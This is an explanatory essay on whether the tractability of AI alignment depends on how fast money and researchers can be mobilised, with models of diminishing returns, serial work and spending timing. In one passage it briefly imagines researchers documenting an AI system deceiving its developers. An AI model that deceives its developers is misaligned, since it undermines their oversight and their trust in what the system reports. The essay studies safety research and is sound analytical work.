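# Whether the tractability of AI alignment depends on how quickly funding and researchers can be mobilised

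## What tractability and mobilisation mean for alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. In much of today's practice, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they rated well. This may stop working on later systems, because people may not be able to follow a system's plans or programs well enough to rate them reliably. Alignment is part of a wider research field, technical AI safety, which also includes work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Most counts of people and money cover that wider field, so anyone who takes them as counts of alignment work will overestimate it.

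Unlike most research problems, alignment has a deadline, because it must be good enough by the time systems that could cause a catastrophe exist. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length on the problem, feared that people would have to get the answer right on the "first critical try", before anyone had found the simple methods that work. He did not claim that any of the difficulties he listed would defeat human science given a hundred years.

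Nobody knows when the deadline falls. People's timelines are the probabilities they assign to when such systems will arrive, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is too thin to pin the date down. Slower AI development would move the deadline later, giving researchers time to finish more of the safety work already under way. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates this benefit from the benefits of gradual change.

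If alignment needs more work than its present researchers can do in time, its chance of success may depend on mobilisation, which means bringing new money and researchers into productive work on the problem. Whether the speed of mobilisation determines that chance depends on what "tractable" means, and the usual definition is awkward for a problem with a deadline.

### The tractability ratio

In ordinary speech "tractable" means something like "solvable". Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, use the word for a ratio:

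$$\text{tractability} = \frac{\text{share of the problem solved}}{\text{proportional increase in resources}}$$

The ratio is one of three factors in a framework for comparing causes. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at what became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the reference entry *ITN framework* (2022). The other two factors are importance (how much good a full solution would do) and neglectedness (how large a proportional increase in resources one extra dollar buys). The product of the three is the good done per extra dollar.

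*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, restates the ratio as the fraction of the remaining problem that people would expect to solve if they doubled the direct effort on it. When 80,000 Hours adopted this definition in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), it suggested that a doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, but only a further 1% where progress is slow.

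This scoring treats a 10% chance of solving everything as equal to a certain tenth of a solution. That matters a lot for alignment, where a method that keeps a dangerous system in line nine times out of ten may be worth very little. "Share solved" therefore makes more sense here as the increase in the probability that alignment is good enough by the deadline. There is probably a limit to that increase. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), an essay on the misuse of such back-of-the-envelope calculations, gives the example that no amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI agents to roughly zero. Research addresses only part of the problem, and more funding for it cannot solve the rest.

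The ratio also contains no date. Take an invented field of 100 researchers with ten years until the deadline. Left alone, it will do 1,000 researcher-years of work. (Research effort, the amount of work done, usually comes in researcher-years, sometimes with an adjustment for quality; headcounts usually come in full-time equivalents, or FTEs, so that two half-time researchers count as one.) Now let a donor pay to double the headcount, and let recruits need two years before they do anything useful. If the donor decides today, the new people add 800 researcher-years, an 80% increase. If the donor decides in year five, they add 300. If the donor decides in year eight, they add nothing. In symbols, with $N$ recruits, a deadline $D$ years away, a decision in year $s$ and a lag of $l$ years, the added effort is

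$$N \times \max(0,\; D - s - l).$$

So the same doubling of headcount can increase effort greatly or not at all. Measuring resources as effort completed before the deadline fixes the ratio, but how much effort a given sum can buy then depends on how much time is left. 80,000 Hours concedes that it has no general way to handle problems that will receive far more effort in future than they do now. It suggests looking at where resources are heading as well as their current level.

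The example also treats every researcher-year as interchangeable, and many people in the field doubt that. Some work is serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another, so extra people cannot much reduce the calendar time it takes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, built a toy model of this in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In the model, alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years, of which 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do side by side. The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. If the deadline is 26 years away, all four long pieces must be started within the first year. The five-year pieces can wait, since 180 people who began in year 21 would still finish them. But if any long piece has not been started by year two, no number of new researchers can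 finish it in time.

Soares invented those figures for illustration and said that his real picture was more complicated. One reader objected that mathematics and theory are unusually serial, and that engineering parallelises much better, as the pace of wartime technology suggests. The reply was that alignment had not yet become a well-specified engineering problem. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), also counted serial depth as a reason to start early, but he was least sure of this factor because the business examples he knew of had lead times of at most a couple of years. The strength of this reason depends heavily on whether the true figure is nearer two years or twenty-five.

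### Three questions that people run together

People discussing tractability conflate three questions: how likely alignment is to succeed overall, how much one more researcher would add, and how much a tenfold expansion of the field would add. Answering one does very little to answer the others.

Someone who thinks success is 95% likely must think expansion can add at most five percentage points, but may also believe that the first few recruits would add most of them. Someone who puts success at 10% might do so because the field is too small, in which case a tenfold expansion could greatly improve the odds, or because the problem needs an idea nobody has had, in which case the expansion might do little.

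The value of one more researcher can also be a poor guide to the value of ten times as many. The usual assumption is that returns diminish, so each further unit of money or labour adds less progress than the one before. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (Kwa, 2022) assumes more specifically that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem, which makes a tenfold expansion worth about 3.3 doublings. A commenter on that essay offered COVID-19 vaccines as a counterexample. Early in the pandemic, going from $1 million to $2 million of spending could not have given an appreciable chance of vaccinating the world, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could. An extra million was therefore worth almost nothing on its own, even though a large expansion was worth a great deal. Heavily serial problems tend to show the opposite pattern, in which one person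 who starts a neglected line of work early may matter even though the thousandth person to join it does not.

It is also risky to infer what one person should do from what humanity should do. Wiblin (2017), in *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it*, described telling people he advised that extra effort on a problem such as climate change would bring slower progress than they thought. Some replied that the world should then put in more effort. Wiblin granted that they might be right about the world, but argued that slower progress still made the problem a worse choice for one more person if everyone else's effort stayed the same.

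A ratio defined by doubling is related to both the second question and the third, but using it to answer either one requires some assumption about how returns change as resources grow.

### From a donor's decision to a safer system

At least six steps separate a donor's money from an AI system that behaves better: the donor decides to give, somebody makes a grant, an organisation hires, the recruits train, they do alignment research, and developers adopt what they find.

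Every step takes time, for different reasons. A donor has to become convinced that the problem is real and that somebody competent is working on it. A grant-maker has to compare proposals. An organisation needs managers before it can take on staff, and a new organisation needs founders before it has managers. A recruit with a strong background in machine learning still has to learn which questions are open and which approaches have already failed. The people best placed to teach this are existing researchers, who do less research while they teach, so fast growth can slightly reduce output at first. The research itself then takes time. Finally, a developer has to build the result into the relevant AI system, and a good method that appears a month after that system is deployed may be too late.

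For the first cohort these delays add up, because people must be hired before they can be trained. Later cohorts can follow sooner because an organisation can hire one group while it trains another. Money also shortens some steps more than others. A high salary can attract an experienced engineer who needs little training, but it cannot make a year-long experiment finish in a month.

Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money, or the number of new people, that a field can put to good use in a given period. It can be zero, for example when a field has no organisations to fund. Another commenter on Kwa's essay had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but gave up on it after finding no organisation working on it. The commenter thought that money might create such organisations over a long enough period, but was unsure how easily.

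Research tools, like institutions, can limit how much effort a project can use. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of a team trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody must identify, install and test each improvement, usually over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people work at once. Until somebody builds them, the project can use only so much effort, and Trammell argues that this limit applies to machine researchers as well as human ones.

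### A sudden influx at some later date

So far we have assumed that the donor chooses the date, but events might determine it instead. Suppose a terrible AI accident occurs, or researchers document an AI system deceiving its developers in a way that convinces sceptical colleagues, or AI comes to make up so much of the economy that everyone has a stake in keeping it reliable. Money and talent would then pour into alignment. In a strong version of this scenario, more than nine-tenths of all the resources ever spent on the problem arrive between that date and the deadline.

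COVID-19 is mixed evidence for this. In early 2020 the United States went from dismissing the virus to locking down within weeks, which few people worried about it in February had expected. It is much less clear that the pandemic led to a comparable effort to prevent the next one.

The expected influx changes which work is worth doing now. If thousands of capable researchers will arrive in a few years, a result that any of them could produce in their first month has little lasting value today. It is more valuable to do work that will make the newcomers useful, such as stating the open problems precisely, recording failed approaches, and setting up training programmes and organisations that can take on staff. Ord reached a similar conclusion in July 2014. He argued that because we foresee the distant future poorly, specific research done early is quite likely to address the wrong risk or duplicate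 what others would have done anyway, and could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought that work that grows a field or corrects its direction could be worth ten times as much when done early, though he warned that growing too quickly might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away and recommended about a decade of such groundwork before the emphasis moved to direct research, so on his schedule that move is now due.

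Whether it makes sense for donors to save their money, or for researchers to build skills elsewhere, depends on how long before the deadline the influx arrives. If there is enough time for new money to pass through all six steps, waiting does little harm and brings better information. If there isn't, the late money achieves almost nothing, and the only serial work that finishes is work that somebody began before the influx. People who wait also arrive at the same time as many others, when one more person adds least.

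Evidence that persuades AI researchers sooner lengthens the interval by bringing the influx forward. Delaying dangerous systems can also lengthen it, and helps most if the delay comes after the influx, when each extra year contains far more research. If the delay postpones the influx by the same amount, it adds only years at today's low level of effort.

### Four positions

The first position is that faster growth in funding and researchers would greatly raise the odds of solving alignment. Its supporters say that the effort so far has been tiny compared with the effort to build AI, so slow progress is weak evidence that the problem is hard. They also say that the much larger machine-learning community includes people who could make a difference if they were recruited soon.

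Others hold that the main limit on progress is insight or calendar time. On this view, researchers with original ideas tend to work in separate directions, so having four times as many won't get the work done in a quarter of the time, and the decisive steps may have to happen in sequence however much money is available.

A third group expects AI developers to solve the problem whether or not the field outside their companies grows, because developers need systems that do what customers ask and already employ capable people to work on it. Barnett makes a related argument in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that society will respond strongly to AI even if effective altruists do nothing, because societies over-regulate new technologies more often than they under-regulate them.

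The fourth position is that AI labour will make human recruitment matter less. Its supporters look to automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work of proposing, running and analysing experiments. Barnett suggests that once people have aligned a model slightly smarter than themselves, they can use it to help align a smarter one, and so on.

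## Models of how success rises with research effort

The four positions disagree partly about how much work alignment needs, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Simple models can still show how the value of faster growth depends on that amount, although most of their inputs for alignment are guesses.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

Giving every child a laptop would be hard, but people can estimate the cost fairly well. Nobody can estimate as well how much effort it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or prove the Goldbach conjecture, an old claim about prime numbers. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for problems of this second kind in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In the model, people solve a problem completely once their effort reaches a certain threshold, and not at all before that, but they don't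 know where the threshold is.

Suppose it lies somewhere between $E_{\min}$ and $E_{\max}$, and every tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain it. Statisticians call this distribution log-uniform, because it is flat on a logarithmic scale. On that scale the whole range has a width of $\ln(E_{\max}/E_{\min})$, and a field that has done $E$ researcher-years of work has covered $\ln(E/E_{\min})$ of it. Its chance of success is the fraction covered:

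$$P(E) = \frac{\ln(E/E_{\min})}{\ln(E_{\max}/E_{\min})}$$

With bounds of 1,000 and 10,000,000 researcher-years, each tenfold increase in total effort adds 25 percentage points to the probability of success, because the range spans four factors of ten. A doubling adds $\ln 2/\ln 10{,}000$, or about 7.5 points, whether from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 or from one million to two million. A single extra researcher-year therefore adds a thousand times more at 1,000 researcher-years than at one million.

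These bounds are deliberately wide because Cotton-Barratt meant the model for cases where no tenfold range of effort holds more than about 30% of the probability. The model doesn't quite fit if someone can narrow the effort needed for alignment to a thousandfold range, since at least one of the three tenfold ranges within it would then hold a third or more of the probability.

The model is easy to misapply because $E$ is all the work ever done on the problem, which does not double when the number of researchers doubles. For example, a hypothetical field of 200 researchers has done 1,000 researcher-years of work without success and has five years left before the deadline. At some point it expands tenfold to 2,000 people, and the new researchers are useful from the day they arrive.

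| When the field expands | Total effort by the deadline (researcher-years) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 11,000 | 26% |
| After two years | 7,400 | 22% |
| After four years | 3,800 | 14% |
| Never | 2,000 | 7.5% |

Expanding immediately raises the chance of success by about 18 percentage points, and waiting four years loses nearly two-thirds of that gain. Even so, late expansion nearly doubles the chance of success, because 2,000 people do more work in the final year than 200 people do in all five.

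In this model, if 10,000 researcher-years have not produced a solution, the next doubling has a 10% chance of success instead of 7.5%, because the easiest possibilities have been ruled out. The chance rises only because the model has an upper bound. After five million researcher-years of failure, the model would make success certain in the next five million, which nobody should believe. Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper bound. Under that distribution, each doubling has the same chance of success however many earlier doublings have failed.

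Both versions assume the problem has a solution. In a reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying the result by the probability that it does. Failed research should also lower that probability. Someone who was 80% sure that alignment was solvable, and then saw 10,000 researcher-years fail, should now be 75% sure. That brings the value of the next doubling back down to 7.5%.

A harder issue for alignment is that this kind of updating requires people to recognise success. A method could pass every test on systems that people can check and then fail on the first system they can't. Researchers who can't tell whether they have succeeded might stop too early, or keep working on a problem they have already solved.

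### One threshold or many smaller problems

Research fields usually contain many problems, and solving some of them is worth something even if the rest stay open, so a threshold model may not fit. Cotton-Barratt argues separately that returns are roughly logarithmic in this case too. For example, a field might have ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about ten, and ten that take about a hundred. If harder problems are no more valuable on average, each group delivers about the same benefit, so every tenfold increase in effort produces about the same amount of progress.

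The order in which people tackle the problems makes little difference to the returns. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, a field had 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers worked on all of them at once. An extra unit of effort was about one-quarter as valuable after 1,000 units as after 200, compared with one-fifth under strictly logarithmic returns.

The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and people who disagree about alignment would disagree about whether that is the case. If alignment consists of many separate safeguards that each remove some of the danger, returns should be fairly smooth and adding people should help predictably. But if nearly all of the difficulty lies in one question, such as how to give a system a goal that survives large increases in its abilities, the field could solve dozens of easier problems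 and hardly improve its chances.

Some historical evidence suggests that returns to research are logarithmic. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Cotton-Barratt adds that US drug approvals followed a similar pattern, though picking the easiest drugs first may not be the only reason. Returns may be better in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors rises with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under the square-root relationship, a field with ten times as many contributors has roughly three times as many first-rate ones. Alignment is a young field, so this finding is mildly encouraging for expanding it, but counting contributors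 is a crude way to measure progress.

The usual explanation for logarithmic returns may also be circular. According to *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, it requires promising ideas to vary in quality over many orders of magnitude, which to a large extent "assumes the conclusion". A logarithmic model is a reasonable default for people who know very little, but it is weak evidence about alignment in particular.

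Some people apply the doubling rule to risk instead. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* suggested that each doubling of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort might cut the risk by some fixed percentage. The commenter also thought that 500 people would be much more than half as likely as 1,000 to avert disaster. If the risk starts at 50% and each doubling removes a tenth of what remains, a tenfold increase in effort brings the risk down to about 35%. If each doubling removes only a twentieth, the risk falls to about 42%. Nobody has measured how much each doubling reduces the risk.

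*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) models risk as falling in a straight line over time. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. He reasoned that diminishing returns slow progress, while a growing field and more relevant AI models to experiment on speed it up, so the effects might roughly cancel. A straight line is compatible with logarithmic returns if effort grows exponentially, because the logarithm of effort then rises linearly over time. With the four-factor range used above, a field whose cumulative effort grew by about 10% a year would remove one point a year, and one growing by 20% a year would remove about two. McAleese called his figures very uncertain.

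### When many people work at once

So far a researcher-year has counted the same whether 600 people work for five years or 3,000 people work for one. Growth economists do not usually assume this. Many of them use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

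Here $A$ is the level of technology, $I$ is the research input (such as the number of researchers), and $\theta$ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much progress rises when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles that year's progress if $\lambda$ is 1, but less than doubles it if $\lambda$ is below 1, because people duplicate one another's work. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

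To compare two schedules, leave $\beta$ aside and let $L$ researchers make progress in proportion to $L^{\lambda}$ each year. Six hundred researchers working for five years then produce $5 \times 600^{\lambda}$. Three thousand researchers who arrive for the last year alone produce $3{,}000^{\lambda}$. Both groups do 3,000 researcher-years of work, but the ratio of their progress is

$$\frac{3{,}000^{\lambda}}{5 \times 600^{\lambda}} = 5^{\lambda - 1}.$$

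If $\lambda$ is 0.75, the late surge yields about 67% as much progress as the steady effort, and the final year would need about 5,100 researchers to match it. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the surge yields about 45% as much, and the final year would need 15,000.

A low $\lambda$ is therefore a reason to start early and spread spending out, and also to expect less from growth of any kind. If we replace researcher-years with this measure of progress in the logarithmic model, a tenfold headcount over the same period is worth about 19 points if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and 12.5 if $\lambda$ is 0.5, down from 25. The penalty for lateness also looks smaller in this model. Getting 67% of the progress lowers the probability of success by about 4 points, and getting 45% lowers it by about 9. Duplicated work therefore makes a late surge inefficient but far from useless.

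### Where estimates of λ come from

Most data cannot separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$. When research effort and technology both grow exponentially, their growth rates determine only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives a ratio of about 0.27. This ratio is equally consistent with a $\lambda$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 3.7, which would make the late surge as good as the steady effort, and with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 1.8, which would make it less than half as good.

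Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents from these data. Their best fit for $\lambda$ was 1.33, with a standard error of more than 0.8, so the data are consistent with heavy duplication, no duplication, and even researchers speeding each other up. They could not rule out a $\lambda$ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of figures provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

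Modellers therefore tend to choose a value for $\lambda$. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assembled the productivity data, set it to 1 for their main estimate, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 0.75 from the same work. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. At those values, the late surge would yield only 38% or 25% as much as the steady effort, respectively. However, *GATE* measures research input in dollars instead of people, and it acknowledges that the most reliable estimates are of the overall ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates this ratio for AI research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Its measure of effort combines researchers with the computing power they use,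 so it cannot isolate the contribution of extra people either.

The best support for a $\lambda$ well below 1 is a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite as finding fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. A sudden influx of researchers into a field would be better evidence about $\lambda$ than decades of smooth growth, because the number of researchers would jump before the technology had time to change.

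Even a precise figure for the US economy might not apply to alignment. Economists try to measure productivity, but alignment researchers have no agreed unit of progress. A field that grows quickly may also recruit people who are less productive on average than those already in it, which would look like duplication in the data. McAleese mentions an opposite effect: if progress depends on a few exceptional people, a larger pool is more likely to contain them.

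How much researchers duplicate one another's work also depends on how they divide it up. Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches, exactly one of which works, and nobody knows which. If ten teams each try a different approach, they are certain to find the answer, and each team adds as much to the chance of success as the one before. If they all try the same approach, they have only a 10% chance. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) discusses basic research in which only one approach is right, and warns that counting simultaneous discoveries understates how much effort people duplicate. In alignment, $\lambda$ is therefore partly a choice. Funders can raise it by backing several dissimilar approaches, and a rush of newcomers into the year's most popular technique would lower it.

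### Work that has to happen in order

In the economists' equation, enough extra people can always make up for lost time. Serial work removes that possibility. Suppose alignment needs four years of theoretical work that nobody can hurry, followed by 3,000 researcher-years of engineering that any number of people can share. With $L$ engineers the total time in years is

$$T = 4 + \frac{3{,}000}{L}.$$

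Six hundred engineers finish the project in nine years, and 3,000 finish it in five. Meeting a deadline four and a half years away takes 6,000 engineers, and no number is enough if the deadline is less than four years away.

Soares bases his case for taking serial work seriously, meaning work whose steps must happen in order, on the history of mathematics and physics. In *A note about differential technological development* he argues that technical fields often build up around subtly bad concepts. A new generation then learns enough of the existing machinery to see the problem clearly, and is young enough to find a different way of looking at it. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, five years will not be enough, however many people join. He thought work would parallelise well if it observed the behaviour of existing systems or tried to understand what a particular AI system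 is thinking, but badly if it developed theories of minds and optimisation.

His toy model needs 900 researcher-years of parallel work. He considered it realistic that this would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. A funder would then pay for 18,000 researcher-years to get 900 useful ones.

Much of the disagreement that followed was about what counts as finishing. One reader was convinced by the argument if success requires a comprehensive theory of alignment, but thought that a practical craft might be good enough for systems of roughly human ability. Those systems could then help develop the craft for their successors, provided that alignment stayed ahead of capabilities at each stage. Another reader pointed out that people often learn which serial problems matter by doing parallel work, so the two are hard to rank in advance. In reply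 to the point about engineering, a defender of the original argument agreed that a field could put an enormous number of engineers to work once somebody had found the right framework, though on this view more engineers add little before then. Nobody in these exchanges offered evidence for how long the serial part would take.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Training newcomers slows the existing staff, and a larger team spends more time coordinating. The number of pairs who may need to talk to each other rises from 45 in a team of ten to 1,225 in a team of fifty.

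Time spent on training matters most when the deadline is close. Suppose a team of ten takes on five recruits, who need six months of training, and each recruit takes up 40% of an experienced colleague's time during that period. Training uses one researcher-year of the team's work. Afterwards the recruits add five researcher-years of work per year, so they make up the loss in about ten weeks. Hiring them increases the team's total work if the deadline is more than about eight and a half months away, and reduces it if the deadline is closer. Brooks's law is thus a strong reason not to reinforce a safety team a few months before a company releases a dangerous system. It applies much less to a field with years to go, where new people can form separate groups that need little coordination.

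### Discoveries that wait for other discoveries

A more radical objection is that money has little influence on when breakthroughs happen. Different people have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that discoveries follow soon after their prerequisites, whoever is working on them, and that neither genius nor generous funding determines the date. Funders cannot get around this by paying for the prerequisites, because those have prerequisites of their own. For alignment, the missing prerequisite may be the advanced AI itself, because it is hard to see how anyone could understand a system well enough to control it without also knowing how to build it.

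Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that particular individuals are replaceable, but weaker evidence that the size of a field doesn't affect how soon it makes discoveries. If ten people are in a position to make a discovery, two of them may well make it in the same year, but a hundred people might have made it sooner. The objection also sets a high standard, since early safety work can reduce a risk without guaranteeing that a technology is safe.

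Still, a moderate version of the objection weakens the case for early growth. McAleese expected alignment research to become more relevant as the deadline approaches, because researchers will know which techniques the dangerous systems use and will have better models to experiment on. In the earlier comparison between 600 researchers who work for five years and 3,000 who work only in the last, the two groups achieve the same amount if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and a researcher in the final year is 1.7 times as productive as in earlier years. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a researcher in the final year must be 3.2 times as productive. Gains of that size are plausible in a field whose subject matter changes so fast. But somebody must recruit and train the 3,000 before the final year begins.

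### Easy, moderately hard and nearly impossible

Faster growth changes the outcome only if alignment needs more work than the field would otherwise have done, and no more than the larger field can do. In the table's example, that means between 2,000 and 11,000 researcher-years. If alignment needs 1,500, the field succeeds without growing. If it needs a million, the field fails even if it expands immediately. If it needs 6,000, the field succeeds if it expands within two years and fails if it waits for four.

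The logarithmic model gives this middle range only about 18% of the probability because it covers such a wide range of difficulties. Suppose instead that someone is confident alignment is moderately hard, and spreads the probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 2,000 and 20,000 researcher-years. The chance of success then depends much more on how soon expansion begins. It is 74% if expansion is immediate, 57% if it starts after two years, 28% if it starts after four years, and zero if there is no expansion.

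If alignment is nearly impossible, more researchers might still help by demonstrating the difficulty clearly and early enough to persuade governments and developers not to build the systems.

Few people state the difficulty of alignment in researcher-years. An alternative measure is the time humanity would take to build human-level AI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, divided by the time it will take as things stand. A ratio near 1 means that alignment adds almost no time. Some machine-learning researchers have held roughly this view, though fewer do now than before. One piece of evidence for it is that today's models mostly do what people ask. Large developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tended to plan as if the ratio were between 1.1 and 1.5, which would make alignment a real problem that ordinary research can manage. The hope that each generation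 of systems will help align the next also fits this range, and it depends on AI abilities improving gradually.

Yudkowsky, Soares and others around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take seriously a ratio of 2 or much more. Their view does not depend on demanding perfection, since Yudkowsky has said he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He has also said that getting even this far is most of the difficulty. They argue from analogies, such as evolution producing humans who do not pursue what it selected for. They also expect training methods to stop working once people can no longer judge a system's output.

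Evidence from current models does little to settle this, because both sides expect today's systems to behave fairly well, since human feedback strongly favours good behaviour wherever people can check it. They disagree about behaviour that people can't check. Experiments that reproduce the feared failures in weaker systems could help, if the two sides first agreed on what each predicts.

Forecasts of catastrophe are a poor substitute for estimates of how hard alignment is, because they also reflect how much work forecasters expect society to do on it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 machine-learning researchers, and the median respondent gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. McAleese notes that Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from unaligned AI this century already allows for a large effort to reduce it.

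### What the models leave out

The bounds on difficulty, the value of $\lambda$ and the length of the serial work all have to come from outside these models, and reasonable choices for them give results ranging from no benefit to a gain of 74 points.

The models also assume that more research effort never lowers the chance of success. But some alignment research makes AI systems more useful and may bring the deadline forward, and the models differ on how much this matters. If immediate expansion shortened the time left from five years to four in the table's example, total effort would fall from 11,000 researcher-years to 9,000 and the chance of success from 26% to 24%, which is still far better than not expanding. In Soares's toy model, with its 25-year tasks and 26-year deadline, losing two years guarantees failure, even if researchers finish all of the parallel work. A funder deciding whether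 to pay for such research has to judge from other evidence which model is closer to the truth.

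## Models of when funders should spend

A donor with money for alignment research can spend it this year, or invest it and pay for more research later. The economist Robin Hanson argued for waiting in an online exchange with Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in alignment. Hanson thought that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources spent on it, and much less on how long the work takes. Invested money grows, and researchers will know more once they can see what the relevant systems look like, so he found it tempting to save now, have a few people watch for signs of trouble, and spend heavily when they appear. He thought this required only enough warning to move the resources, not slow progress in AI.

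Dai replied that the advice makes little sense for researchers, who can't increase the number of researchers later by not working now. For funders, it makes sense only if money will be scarce later, and Dai expected it to be plentiful. Once the danger was obvious, many people would offer money, but the field would still be short of people able to do the work, so a dollar saved until then would buy very little.

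They also disagreed about timelines. Hanson thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, was far off. He offered to bet against a forecast by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty. People who agree on the date can still disagree about whether money spent late will buy useful research, and any model of when to spend has to include an assumption about this.

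Ord's 2014 essay on timing partly answers Dai. Researchers can't store their labour, but they can use it to recruit others. Ord guessed that an early hour of movement building might well produce a hundred hours of work later, whereas money invested in the stock market would take two or three decades to double the labour it could buy. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the subject academically respectable, because that also attracts people. All of this takes years to produce results, which mattered less when most of the risk seemed decades away.

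### Why an unlikely early deadline can deserve more work

A year after Ord's essay, Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) argued that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for direct research now. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so an extra year of work is worth more because returns diminish. Only people working today can help in that case, while many others will be able to help if AI comes late.

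He compared work for a "soon" scenario ($S$), in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with work for a "later" scenario ($L$) covering the five decades after that. If returns are logarithmic, the ratio of their values is

$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L} \times \frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the scenario, $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it, and $r$ is all the work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. Their median answers made the soon scenario 0.22 times as likely as the later one, today's work 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the total work on the later problem ten times as large. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable. The estimates varied enormously, though. Taking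 the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153.

This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do in future. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, under which raising the total work done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher permanently. Extra work is then more valuable on whichever problem has had less work relative to its probability. With the median estimates, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere in between.

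His "soon" period ends in 2035. If someone now thinks the two periods are equally likely and keeps the other median estimates, the first calculation would give a ratio of 15 and the second a ratio of 3, so both would favour preparing for the earlier date.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Cotton-Barratt's method compares kinds of work, but it doesn't tell a funder how much to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that does. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can buy research, buy influence over the companies developing AI, or leave the money invested. With their central guesses filled in, the yearly changes in the fund $M$, the stock of research $R$ and the stock of influence $I$ are

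$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I$$

$$\dot R = x_R^{0.3} - 0.03R$$

$$\dot I = c\,x_I^{0.2}\,I^{0.3} - 0.25I$$

where $x_R$ and $x_I$ are the year's spending on research and influence.

The fund starts at $4 billion. Its growth rate $r$ is 20% a year at first, roughly how fast effective altruists' wealth had been growing, and falls to 8.5% over about a decade. Doubling a year's research spending yields only 23% more research ($2^{0.3} \approx 1.23$), and 3% of the research stock goes out of date each year. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns and loses half its value in less than three years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. The factor $c$, which measures how much influence a dollar buys, had fallen to an estimated 60% of its 2015 level by 2022 and eventually falls to 2%.

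The exponent of 0.3 plays a similar role to the growth economists' $\lambda$, but for dollars instead of people. At this exponent, a funder who squeezes five years of research spending into one year gets about a third as much research as one who spreads it evenly over the five years.

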